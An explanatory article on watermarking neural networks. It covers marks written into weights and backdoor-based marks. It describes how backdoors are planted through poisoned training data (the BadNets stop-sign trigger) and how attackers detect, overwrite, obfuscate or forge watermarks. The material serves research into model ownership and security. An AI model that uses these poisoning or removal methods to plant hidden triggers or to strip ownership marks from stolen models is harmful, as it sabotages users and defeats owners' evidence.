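# Backdoor-based watermarks for neural networks and why backdoor removal erases them

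## How an owner marks a model and later checks for the mark

A watermark for a neural network is a property that the owner deliberately adds so they can later show that another network came from it. The idea comes from photographs, music and film, where publishers hide faint signals that identify a file. To add a backdoor-based watermark, the owner trains the network to give chosen wrong answers to a secret set of inputs. If someone else's network gives the same wrong answers, that is evidence of copying. The technique was originally a way to sabotage networks, and security researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor. They have developed many methods for removing backdoors, which tend to remove the watermark too.

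Owners mark neural networks because they are expensive to train and easy to copy. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) lists the main expenses as large amounts of often proprietary data, heavy computation, and experts to choose the design and the training settings. The trained model is a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can duplicate.

### The dispute

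An owner publishes a model under a licence, sells access to it, or loses it in a leak. Later, a model with much the same abilities appears under another name. The owner says it is a copy, the other party says it is their own work, and a judge has to decide.

Accusations of this kind are now common. In July 2025 an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper reporting an "extraordinary correlation" between a Pangu model from Huawei and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei's lab replied a day later that it had developed and trained the model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). In June 2026 the IT company of Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model called Rio-3.5-Open-397B. Within a day it faced accusations of being a repackaged Qwen, according to *全球AI“黑马神话”一夜反转 被指套壳阿里千问* (2026) by the Chinese newswire Cailian Press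 (财联社). The US government has also complained on behalf of American companies, according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026).

One dispute has reached a final judgment. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched an effect that redraws a user's face as a comic character in real time. Seven weeks later Yiruike's camera app B612 offered an effect that looked almost the same. *科技法治典型案例集*, a technology law casebook from a Beijing party office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), reports that technical experts compared the two models and found that the drawings matched in style, detail and even flaws. The models were also highly similar in structure, convolutional-layer data and other technical features. Yiruike said that an outside party had developed its effect independently, but could not document this. The trial court awarded Douyin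 1.5 million yuan in damages, and the appeal court upheld the ruling on 31 March 2025. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains that the protection came from unfair competition law, not copyright.

The court relied on resemblance, weighing whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model, how closely the structures and parameters agreed, and whether there was proof of independent work. It found direct use of Douyin's model "highly probable", in the wording of National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). But resemblance has limits as evidence, and the Beijing casebook itself warns that models can be "reasonably similar" for lawful reasons, such as both parties building on the same public research. The experts could also examine both models directly, which an owner with only a suspicion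 usually cannot do. A watermark is meant to help with both problems, since an independent developer would be unlikely to reproduce it and some kinds can be detected without looking inside the suspect model.

### What training leaves free

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are functions that take an image and return a probability for each class, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. A classifier computes these probabilities in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights), adds further numbers (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The weights and biases together are the parameters, written θ, and large networks have millions of them or more.

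Training sets the parameters. The trainer starts with images whose correct labels are known and chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from those labels. A common choice for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it:

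$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where L is the loss and η is the size of the step.

This procedure can produce many sets of parameters that work about equally well, because a network usually has far more parameters than its task requires. Li and colleagues treat this redundancy as the basis of all watermarking for networks, because it lets an owner choose a set that also carries a mark. Editing the finished weights by hand would have unpredictable effects on accuracy, so owners generally add the mark during training, through the loss or the training data.

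### A yellow square on a stop sign

The best-known demonstration of a backdoor involves traffic signs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network, and a trainer who wants to sabotage it. The customer will test the network on ordinary images before accepting it, so the sabotaged network must perform normally on them.

The researchers poisoned the training data. They took photographs of American stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They added these images to the ordinary ones and trained as usual, without changing the network's design. The network's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for one trained only on the ordinary images. It labelled 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit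 signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95 per cent confidence.

The yellow square is the trigger, and the network's response to it is the backdoor. Gu and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network and found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture, while the other neurons behaved as before. That separation explains why the backdoor reduced accuracy so little. It also suggests a way to remove the backdoor, since cutting out those neurons might leave the rest of the network working.

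### Three places for a mark

An owner can use the same technique on their own model. They prepare a trigger set, which is a secret list of inputs with the labels that the marked model should give them, and include it in the training data. The inputs may be ordinary pictures with a pattern pasted on, or separate images that have nothing to do with the model's task. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the trigger set and counts the answers that agree with the secret labels. Fu and Li (2023), in *OVLA*, write the test as

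$$\Pr_{x \in D_T}\left[\arg\max f(x) \neq T_L(x)\right] \le \epsilon,$$

where D_T is the trigger set, T_L(x) is the owner's label for the input x, and ε is the share of misses that the verifier will tolerate. With a hundred triggers and ε at 0.05, the suspect model must give at least 95 of the secret labels. The share it gets "right" in this sense is its trigger accuracy.

A weight watermark is embedded in the model's parameters, and the verifier computes it from them. A backdoor-based watermark is embedded in the model's responses to the trigger set. Many papers call weight watermarks "static" and backdoor-based ones "dynamic". A latent watermark, the kind that Fu and Li proposed, is a backdoor response that appears only after the owner adds a perturbation δ, the secret weight key, to the parameters.

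### Who can see the parameters

White-box access to a model means having its parameters, while black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs, typically through an online service. The literature applies these terms to two different people, the verifier and the attacker. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) calls a watermark "white-box" if the verifier needs the parameters, and an attack "white-box" if the attacker needs them.

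An attacker's access to the original model can differ from the owner's access to the copy. Suppose a company downloads a model with public weights, alters it, and sells access to the result online under its own brand. The company has white-box access to the original, but the owner has only black-box access to the copy. A backdoor-based watermark suits this case because the owner can send the triggers as if they were a customer's queries. The owner can't check a weight watermark until somebody, perhaps a court, obtains the copy's parameters. A latent watermark has the same limitation, since the verifier must add δ to the suspect's parameters before testing the response.

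Conversely, an owner may keep the parameters private and sell only the model's answers, so the attacker can only query it. If the attacker then publishes the weights of the model they built, the owner can inspect that model fully. "Black-box watermark" therefore describes the access the owner needs to check for the mark, not the access the thief has. A thief who has the parameters can examine individual neurons, retrain the model and compute gradients through it.

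Black-box access also varies in how much it reveals. Lukas and colleagues assume a service that returns the full list of probabilities. A service that returns only the top label gives a verifier or an attacker less information.

### What a good mark must do

The first requirement is fidelity, meaning that the mark must not reduce the model's accuracy. An owner will not accept a noticeably worse product to have evidence for a future lawsuit.

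The mark must also survive changes to the model, a property known as robustness. Li and colleagues distinguish a robust mark, which withstands the ordinary processing a customer might carry out, from a secure mark, which an attacker can destroy only by badly damaging the model. The second standard is the one that matters against a thief, and it is much harder to meet.

Finally, the test must not find the mark in unmarked models, since in court such a false alarm would wrongly implicate an honest developer. Lukas and colleagues call this requirement integrity. They point out that robustness means little without it, because a test that labeled every model as marked would pass every robustness check. Li and colleagues note that it is fairly easy to design a mark that the test always finds in an unaltered marked model, but that nobody can guarantee a false-alarm rate of zero. The owner can only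 estimate that rate and choose a threshold that makes it acceptably small.

Researchers also want watermarks to meet other requirements, such as being hard to detect without the owner's key and requiring little computation to embed. Some marks must also carry a message, such as a code that identifies the customer who leaked the model. A longer message generally reduces robustness or accuracy somewhat.

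### How a copy comes to differ from the original

Someone who copies a model usually changes it, often by fine-tuning, pruning or distillation. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on new data and with a small fraction of the original compute. Pruning makes a model smaller by setting the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, or by removing whole neurons. Distillation trains a new model, which watermarking papers often call a surrogate, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one.

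All three have legitimate uses, so a change to the weights is not evidence of wrongdoing. Their effect on a backdoor depends on how they are applied. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored network for American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, they retrained only the final layers and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The new network was 74.9 per cent accurate on clean images and 61.6 per cent accurate on images with the trigger. A network fine-tuned from one with no backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was present, so part of the backdoor had survived. However, the surviving effect was a loss of accuracy, and a watermark check requires the trigger to produce particular labels.

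Unlike with the other two methods, an attacker using distillation may never touch the original parameters, so a weight watermark does not transfer directly to the new model. A backdoor response transfers only if the original's answers to the attacker's queries happen to convey it, and those queries are unlikely to include the secret triggers. Distillation is also central to current disputes between AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports OpenAI's allegation that its competitor Moonshot had used the method on a wide scale.

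### What an attacker may attempt

A removal attack produces a model that is about as accurate as the marked one but no longer passes the watermark check. Lukas and colleagues judge such attacks on the resources they require as well as on whether they succeed. Resources matter because anyone with enough data and computing power can train an unmarked model from scratch and has no need to steal one. A removal attack is therefore a threat to the extent that it requires fewer resources than training from scratch.

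An attacker uses a detection attack to learn whether a model carries a mark and, if possible, what the mark is. This is often the first step in removal, because an attacker who can reconstruct the trigger can train the model to ignore it. Knowing the trigger also lets the attacker filter out the owner's test queries as they arrive.

An ambiguity attack leaves the owner's mark in place but stops it from proving ownership. The attacker presents a second watermark in the same model, so both parties pass the test. Fu and Li describe two ways to do this. In the first, the attacker fine-tunes the stolen model to embed their own mark. A judge who can examine both parties' models may be able to identify the owner, because the stolen copy contains both marks and the owner's original contains only one. In the second, the attacker searches for a key and trigger set that the unchanged model already satisfies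 by accident. This forgery also works on the owner's original, so comparing the models does not help.

A false claimant may be able to find a key that fits someone else's model. Fu and Li observe that almost any network has some pattern that will cause errors across many images if it is large enough, even if nobody planted it. In their proposed defence for latent watermarks, a trusted authority issues each owner's key by applying a fixed function to a text that the owner supplies. This prevents a claimant from finding a key that happens to fit someone else's model and then registering it as their own. The authority can also judge ownership claims.

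## From 2017: marks written into the weights, and what a holder of the weights can see

The earliest watermark for neural networks was a weight watermark. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) showed how an owner could store a string of bits in one layer of an image classifier and recover it with a secret key. Many later schemes vary this design, and several of the main attacks on weight watermarks were first developed against it.

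### Storing bits in a layer

Uchida and colleagues used a convolutional layer, which consists of filters. A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across its input. Each filter produces one channel of output, a grid of numbers that records how strongly each part of the input matches the filter. A filter that is S weights high, S wide and D channels deep contains M = S × S × D weights.

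The owner first averages all the layer's filters, position by position, so that their order doesn't affect the result. Anyone can shuffle the filters without changing what the network computes, as long as they rearrange the next layer to match. The owner then flattens the average filter into a list of M numbers, written w.

The secret key is a matrix X with one row for each bit of the message and M columns. The owner fills it with random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. To read bit j, the verifier multiplies each number in w by the matching entry in row j, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

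$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An unmarked model gives bits that agree with the owner's message about half the time, as coin tosses would. To make them all agree, the owner adds a term to the training loss:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w), \qquad E_R(w) = -\sum_j \left[ b_j \log y_j + (1-b_j)\log(1-y_j) \right],$$

where E₀ is the ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the new term, and y_j is the sum for bit j after the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has squeezed it to a value between 0 and 1. The term E_R is small when every sum has the right sign and lies well away from zero. The matrix stays fixed throughout, and gradient descent changes the network's weights to suit it. *DICTION* (2022) recasts this as training a single artificial neuron. The average filter supplies the neuron's weights, the rows of X are its training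 examples, and the message bits are their labels.

For example, suppose a layer has two filters of three weights each, (0.4, −0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, −0.4, 0.0). Their average is w = (0.3, −0.3, 0.3). If the rows of X are (1, 0.5, −1) and (0.5, −1, 1), multiplying each row by w entry by entry and adding the results gives −0.15 and 0.75. The negative sum is read as the bit 0 and the positive sum as the bit 1.

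The owner wants both bits to be 1. Gradient descent on E_R moves w in the direction of each row multiplied by (b_j − y_j). Here y is 0.46 for the wrong bit and 0.68 for the right one, so the wrong bit's row is multiplied by 0.54 and the right bit's row by 0.32. A step of 0.2 in the combined direction adds about (0.14, −0.01, −0.04) to w, which the owner can do by adding the same amounts to both filters. The new average is (0.44, −0.31, 0.26). The sums become about 0.03 and 0.79, and both bits are now 1. In real training, the ordinary loss also changes the same weights at every step, so training arrives at values that work for both the network's original task and the watermark.

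### What the mark costs

Uchida and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They stored 256 bits in a layer whose average filter had 576 weights. The marked network mislabelled 7.97 per cent of the test images, compared with 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. Fine-tuning changed none of the bits. Setting the smallest 65 per cent of the layer's weights to zero also changed none, and setting the smallest 80 per cent to zero changed only two.

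These results depended on spreading each bit over the whole layer. When the researchers tied each bit to one averaged weight instead, the error rose to 8.21 per cent and a conspicuous peak appeared in the distribution of the layer's weights. When they wrote the message into a finished network by adjusting its weights without regard to the classification task, the error had reached 10.57 per cent by the time every bit was correct. A message too long for the layer also raised the error, to 8.93 per cent when they put 2,048 bits into a layer with 1,152 averaged weights.

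Two later schemes kept the secret matrix and changed what the verifier reads. DeepMarks embeds its mark in much the same way, but the verifier compares the result with the owner's signature to get a correlation score between −1 and 1. DeepSigns uses activations, the numbers a hidden layer produces when the network processes an input. The owner feeds in secret images, and the average activations for each class encode the bits. A DeepSigns mark therefore depends on chosen inputs, as a backdoor-based watermark does, but the verifier still needs white-box access to see the hidden layer.

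Watermarking lowers a model's accuracy by a small but not always negligible amount. Lukas and colleagues measured losses of about one percentage point for most schemes, both on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. DeepMarks reduced accuracy the least, while DeepSigns reduced it by more than three points on ImageNet.

### What the weights reveal

A thief who has the model's file can read and change every weight, but this does not guarantee that they can see the watermark. Detecting a watermark and reading its message are separate tasks, and the thief may succeed at only one.

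Reading the message requires the matrix X, which can be proved for Uchida's scheme as follows. Suppose the owner had wanted bit j to be 0 instead of 1 and had reversed the sign of every entry in row j. The loss E_R would have been the same for every w, so training would have produced the same weights. The owner draws the entries from a distribution centred on zero, so a row and its negation are equally likely. The same weights could therefore have come from any message of that length with equal probability, so a thief without X learns nothing about the bits from the weights.

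Noticing the mark is easier. Uchida and colleagues compared histograms of the weights and found that their random matrix caused no significant change. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) showed that the scheme does alter the distribution of the weights, enough for an attacker to detect the mark and estimate its length. The attacker measures the standard deviation of the weights, which grows with the length of the message. One would expect this from the loss, because each bit pushes w along its own random row. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the pushes mostly add to the size of w instead of cancelling.

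The trace also depends on how the owner trains the network. Uchida and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent. *Adam and the Ants* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González, 2020) compared it with Adam, a popular alternative that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This makes the steps similar in size, so they differ mainly in direction, up or down. When the researchers used Adam to put 256 bits into a network that removes noise from photographs, the weights moved in unison and gathered in two tall spikes on either side of zero. Gradient descent left no such spikes. The paper proposes transforming the weights with a second secret matrix, which reduces the change in the distribution to roughly the level of gradient descent.

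Wang and Kerschbaum used their estimate of the message's length to remove the mark by overwriting it. The attacker generates a random matrix of the same size as the owner's and uses it to train a message of their own into the layer. Both messages depend on the same weights, so training in the new message disturbs the owner's.

New bits corrupt fewer of the old ones when the layer has more weights. In preliminary tests by Uchida and colleagues, 256 new bits corrupted 30.9 per cent of the old ones in a layer with 576 averaged weights, 8.6 per cent in one with 1,152, and 0.4 per cent in one with 2,304. Even in the smallest layer, the old mark would still have been evidence against a thief, because the model matched 69 per cent of its bits, while an unmarked model would match about 50 per cent of 256 bits, give or take 3 points. But the attacker can write a longer message. *Performance Comparison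 of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018) reports that the share of wrong bits rose from 30.9 to 52.7 per cent as the attacker's message grew from one to four times the size of the weights that carried the mark, which left the model indistinguishable from an unmarked one. DeepSigns lost no bits in the same test.

### Training against a detector

Both weaknesses led to a new scheme from the same researchers. Wang and Kerschbaum (2021), in *RIGA*, had the owner train a second network, a detector, alongside the model. The detector receives the weights of marked and unmarked models and learns to tell them apart. Meanwhile the model's training penalises any weights that the detector recognises as marked:

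$$E_0 + \lambda_1 E_{wm} + \lambda_2 E_{det},$$

where E_wm is the loss for the message and E_det is the penalty for looking unusual. The two networks improve in alternation, and the marked weights come to resemble ordinary ones.

RIGA also replaces the secret matrix with a small neural network that converts weights into the message. Its designers reasoned that overwriting damages a watermark because a randomly chosen matrix is likely to resemble the owner's at some bit positions, and that a random network is much less likely to resemble the owner's network. They train this extractor together with the model. Because it could learn to output the owner's message for any weights, which would make it worthless as evidence, they also train it to return random messages for unmarked models.

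Wang and Kerschbaum tested the hiding technique against an attacker who knew the architecture, the training data and the marked layer. They trained a new detector on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked models. Without the hiding technique, the detector identified marked models with more than 95 per cent accuracy, whether the mark came from Uchida's scheme, DeepSigns or RIGA. With the technique, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

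The models themselves performed about as well as before. These are the average accuracies with a 256-bit mark:

| Task | Unmarked | Marked with RIGA |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 97.92% | 97.80% |
| Classifying faces by gender | 95.05% | 96.15% |
| Judging whether food reviews are positive | 83.89% | 83.33% |

Overwriting caused no bit errors. Fine-tuning with large steps damaged the mark in the digit classifier, but by the time 15 per cent of the bits were wrong, the classifier was right only about one time in ten, which is no better than guessing.

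Storing a message in the weights therefore does not have to leave a statistical trace. But hiding the trace required the designers to train 500 unmarked models for each task as examples of ordinary weights for the detector. That is feasible for a digit classifier but not for a model that costs millions to train once. An attacker would also need many comparable models. We can infer little from the figures about how conspicuous a mark would be in a single very large network.

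Hiding the mark does nothing against distillation, as Wang and Kerschbaum acknowledge, because the thief trains a surrogate without copying the weights.

### Removing a mark without looking for it

If a removal procedure takes little compute and does little harm to an unmarked model, an attacker can apply it to every model they steal without first checking for a mark.

Lukas and colleagues designed such a procedure, called weight shifting, for their joint test of eleven schemes. They started from the observation that reversing the sign of every filter would reverse every bit in Uchida's scheme. That would also ruin the network, so they looked for a milder change with a similar effect on the average. The attacker subtracts a multiple of the average filter from each filter, adds a little noise, and fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy:

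$$W_i' = W_i - \lambda_1 \overline{W} - \lambda_2 A,$$

where W_i is one of the layer's n filters, W̄ is their average, A is random noise, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two changes.

Leaving out the noise for a moment, the new average is

$$\overline{W}' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(W_i - \lambda_1 \overline{W}\right) = (1-\lambda_1)\,\overline{W}.$$

Each of the verifier's sums is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − λ₁. If λ₁ is below 1, the sums shrink but keep their signs, so the verifier still reads the whole message correctly. If λ₁ is above 1, every sum changes sign and every bit flips. In the toy layer, the sums were 0.03 and 0.79. With λ₁ at 0.9, they fall to 0.003 and 0.079, which the verifier still reads as 1 and 1. With λ₁ at 1.1, they become −0.003 and −0.079, which it reads as 0 and 0.

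The subtraction alone is therefore not a very good attack. Below 1 it leaves the owner's message intact, and above 1 it flips every bit. An unmarked model is as unlikely to get all 256 bits wrong as to get them all right, so an alert owner could present the flipped message as evidence, although a test that only counts matching bits would miss it. The noise and the fine-tuning matter because the subtraction has left the sums so close to zero. Disturbances that were once too small to affect the bits can now push them either way, and the bits begin to look random.

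In the joint test, weight shifting was the only attack that removed Uchida's mark by modifying the stolen model, and it worked on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker changes every convolutional layer, so they don't need to know which one contains the message. They also don't need the matrix or any sign that a mark exists. They need only some training images and the suspicion that the owner may have used a scheme that reads average filters. RIGA also averages the filters when it marks a convolutional layer, but its extractor is not a simple sum, so the derivation does not apply to it directly.

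### Same function, different network

Weight shifting still requires data and some retraining. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that requires neither and leaves every output of the model unchanged.

The attacker adds dummy neurons, which have no combined effect on what the network computes. The simplest kind has outgoing weights of zero, but a verifier can easily find and delete those. Yan and colleagues therefore devised two less obvious kinds. One is a group of neurons that always produce the same value, because their incoming weights are identical, and whose outgoing weights sum to zero. If two such neurons both output 2 and their outgoing weights are 0.7 and −0.7, their contributions to the next layer are 1.4 and −1.4, which cancel.

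The other method splits an existing neuron. Suppose the neuron outputs 2 and has an outgoing weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1. The attacker replaces it with two copies whose outgoing weights are 0.8 and −0.3. The copies contribute 1.6 and −0.6, which still add up to 1.

The attacker then disguises the additions by shuffling the neurons within each layer, and by multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither step changes the output in networks with the usual activation functions. The attacker can also enlarge the filters.

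The first consequence for Uchida's scheme is that the verification program stops with an error. The matrix X has M columns, but the altered layer yields more than M averaged weights, so the multiplication is no longer defined. Uchida and colleagues had warned in 2017 that function-preserving changes to a network's structure could be a severe attack, and left the question for later work.

Because a verifier could fix a size mismatch, Yan and colleagues discarded the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer had its original size, then read the message. In most cases, adding less than 5 per cent of dummy neurons was still enough to push the errors past the threshold for removal. They attacked nine published schemes, including Uchida's, DeepSigns and RIGA, and concluded that all nine needed changes to their verification procedures. The attack left the accuracy of the classifier with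 Uchida's mark unchanged at 91.55 per cent. One of the nine, which stores a scannable QR code in the pattern of a pruned network's connections, would have resisted the attack better than the rest if its designers had provided for layers of the wrong size.

The attack on RIGA disrupts the verifier's assumption about where in the file the marked weights will be. It succeeds even though RIGA's mark is well hidden, because it doesn't use the weight distribution that RIGA disguises.

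Yan and colleagues also asked whether a verifier could undo the attack. A verifier who knew its details could remove the dummy neurons by merging neurons with proportional incoming weights, but still could not read the messages, because the attacker had rescaled the weights by amounts the verifier did not know. If the verifier could also compare the model with the original marked one, they could restore the order of the neurons and the scale of the weights, and recover the mark.

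An owner would normally have kept the original, so this is less of an obstacle. But it weakens the case for a watermark, because a neuron-by-neuron match between the suspect model and the original is already strong evidence of copying.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, present a repair that does not require the original. Their method, CANON, exploits the attacker's need to keep the outputs unchanged. In modern networks, several later layers may use the same channel, so any added channels must cancel or recombine correctly in each of them. CANON runs a small set of inputs through the suspect model and looks for channels that are always zero or always proportional to one another. It merges these channels and adjusts every later layer that uses them. If the old channels y and the new channels y′ satisfy y = My′,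 then Wy = (WM)y′, so CANON replaces a later layer's weights W with WM to keep its result the same.

Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on image networks against combinations of the dummy-neuron methods that were stronger than the original attack. CANON recovered the watermark every time, with no loss of accuracy. The claim that an attacker can permanently remove these marks without degrading the model no longer holds for such networks.

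The repair works in fewer cases than the title suggests. CANON does not carry its corrections through components that mix channels, such as attention, which is central to current language models. It also relies on the redundancy that a function-preserving attack must leave behind. An attacker who accepted a slight change in the outputs could add the neurons and then briefly retrain the model so that the copies are no longer proportional. This would again require data and computation, as weight shifting does.

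### When the bits are not enough

Even a perfectly preserved message is open to an ambiguity attack. The symmetry that keeps a thief from reading Uchida's mark also makes it easy to forge one. A false claimant chooses any 256-bit message, draws a random row for each bit, and flips the row's sign if it gives the wrong bit. The 256 rows form a matrix that extracts the whole message from a model the claimant never altered. This takes little computing power because it involves no training.

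A key is therefore evidence only if its holder can show that they chose it before they had access to the model. Wang and Kerschbaum suggest that owners publish a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the key, which fixes the key without revealing it.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) proposes NeuralMark, a scheme that produces the watermark with a hash function and uses it as a secret filter to select the weights to mark. Because the hash is practically impossible to reverse, a forger can no longer start with the bits that a model happens to give and work backwards to a key. The filter also defends against overwriting, since an attacker with a different watermark will select a different set of weights and leave many of the owner's alone.

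## 2018: backdoors put to use as ownership marks

None of these weight watermarks helps an owner who can reach the suspect model only through an online service. In 2018 two groups of researchers proposed planting a backdoor instead, so that the owner could check for the watermark as an ordinary customer. In Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models*, Beat Buesser of IBM Research calls backdoor poisoning and watermarking "two sides of the same technique", differing mainly in the user's goals.

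Zhang, Gu and colleagues at IBM devised three kinds of trigger in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018). In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues combined backdoors with cryptography so that an owner could later prove which triggers they had chosen. The "weakness" in the title is the spare capacity of large networks, which makes backdoors possible.

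### Logos, noise and unrelated pictures

Zhang and colleagues' logo trigger is a visible mark, such as a short text, that the owner adds to some of the training images. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) gives the company's name as an example. For the noise trigger, the owner instead adds a fixed pattern of random noise. The third kind of trigger consists of whole images from an unrelated field, such as pictures of cars for a model that classifies animals. According to Lukas and colleagues, the owner picks one label at random and gives it to every trigger image.

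With a logo or a noise pattern, the model learns a rule that applies to any image carrying the pattern. The owner can therefore make new test images, and a thief cannot block them with a list of known queries. But the whole secret is a single pattern, which a thief needs to reconstruct only once.

The IBM group tested all three kinds on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and Marc Stoecklin, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that they were "100 percent effective". According to the article, the check does not work on a model that the thief keeps offline, although such a model is harder to profit from. The method also does not protect against someone who reconstructs the model from its answers to queries.

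### A hundred abstract images

Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images and gave each a randomly drawn label, such as "automobile". No common pattern links the images to their labels, so the model has to memorise each one separately, and someone who learns a few of the triggers learns nothing about the others. The drawback is that the owner can test only with those exact images and has to show them to somebody to do so.

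The owner trains on the ordinary images and the triggers together. Gradient descent works through the data in batches, and the owner adds a few triggers to each one. The loss for a batch is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \; - \sum_{x\in B_T} \log p_\theta(T_L(x) \mid x),$$

where B is the batch of ordinary images with their correct labels, B_T is the set of triggers added to it, T_L(x) is the owner's label for trigger x, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y. The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the second rewards the owner's answers on the triggers.

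For CIFAR-10, the researchers added two triggers to each batch of 100 images. One pass through the 50,000 training images takes 500 batches, which include 1,000 trigger presentations, or ten for each trigger. Over the 60 passes of training, each trigger appears about 600 times and each ordinary image 60 times. Adding four or eight triggers per batch gave worse results. The researchers suspected the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the batch.

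An owner can include the triggers from the start of training or add them later by training a finished model further. Adi and colleagues tried both and found that the choice affects how well the mark lasts.

### Committing to the triggers

As with weight watermarks, a key is evidence only if its holder chose it before seeing the model. Otherwise a claimant could run 100 odd images through the model and record the outputs as a key. Adi and colleagues guard against this with cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The owner computes c = Com(x, r) from a secret x and a random string r, then publishes c. Nobody can work out x from c (the hiding property). The owner can later reveal x and r so that anyone can check that they produce c, but cannot find a different x that also fits (the binding property). A cryptographic hash function is enough to build such a scheme.

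The protocol has three steps:

1. **Generate the keys.** The owner chooses the triggers and labels, and draws a random string for each image and each label. All of this is the secret marking key. The owner then computes a commitment to every image and every label, 200 in all for 100 triggers. These commitments are the verification key, which the owner publishes somewhere that records the date, such as a blockchain.
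2. **Mark the model.** The owner trains the triggers into it with the joint loss.
3. **Verify.** The owner gives the marking key to a judge. The judge checks that the labels are wrong for the images, that the images and labels match the published commitments, and that the suspect model gives the owner's label for all but a share ε of the triggers.

Each of the judge's checks prevents a type of fraud. The judge requires the labels to be wrong because a claimant could otherwise commit to a hundred ordinary photographs with their correct labels, and every accurate model would pass. The judge also checks that the triggers match the commitments, so that the claimant can't choose triggers to fit the suspect model.

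The owner should publish the commitments before releasing the model so that their date can support the ownership claim. Adi and colleagues require only that the owner publish them before verification. That requirement alone would not distinguish an owner from a thief who had already committed to images that the model happens to mislabel.

Verification also reveals the secret marking key to the judge, and anyone who obtains the key can retrain the model on the triggers with other labels. This is acceptable if the judge is trustworthy and keeps the key private. For other cases, Adi and colleagues suggest planting several trigger sets and revealing one per dispute, although a model can hold only a limited number before its accuracy falls.

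They also sketch a way to verify the mark in public any number of times, using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But a person has to look at the triggers to confirm that their labels are wrong. The owner therefore commits to more triggers than the mark needs and reveals about half of them, selected at random by a hash of the commitments. If all of those have wrong labels, at least half of the hidden ones almost certainly do too. The owner trains only the hidden ones into the model and proves in zero knowledge that it responds to them. The researchers left a practically efficient version of that proof as an open problem.

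### What the unremovability theorem assumes

Adi and colleagues prove that their construction meets several security requirements. Marking leaves accuracy almost unchanged, nobody can prepare a key that fits models they have not seen, and nobody can use the public commitments to pose as the owner. The most ambitious requirement is unremovability, meaning that a thief has only a negligible chance of producing an accurate model that fails verification. The proof assumes that the thief has the marked model, the published commitments and unlimited correctly labelled images, but much less time than they would need to train an equally good model from scratch.

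The proof begins by replacing one of the owner's commitments with a commitment to an unrelated trigger. Because commitments are hiding, the thief's procedure must give practically the same results as before. We can repeat the swap until none of the original commitments are left. The procedure still works, so it cannot have depended on anything in the verification key.

The next step assumes that the backdoor is "strong", which Adi and colleagues define to include a property they call persistency. If a procedure can turn the marked model into an accurate model without the backdoor within time t, persistency means that it would also produce an accurate model within time t from any other starting model, even a useless one. Such a procedure could therefore train an accurate model from scratch within time t. The proof has already assumed that nobody can train one that quickly, so no such procedure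 exists.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the backdoor is hard to remove. It shows that a watermark made from such a backdoor is equally hard to remove, and that publishing the commitments doesn't help the thief. This is a useful result about the cryptography, but it gives no reason to believe that the backdoors people train into neural networks are hard to remove.

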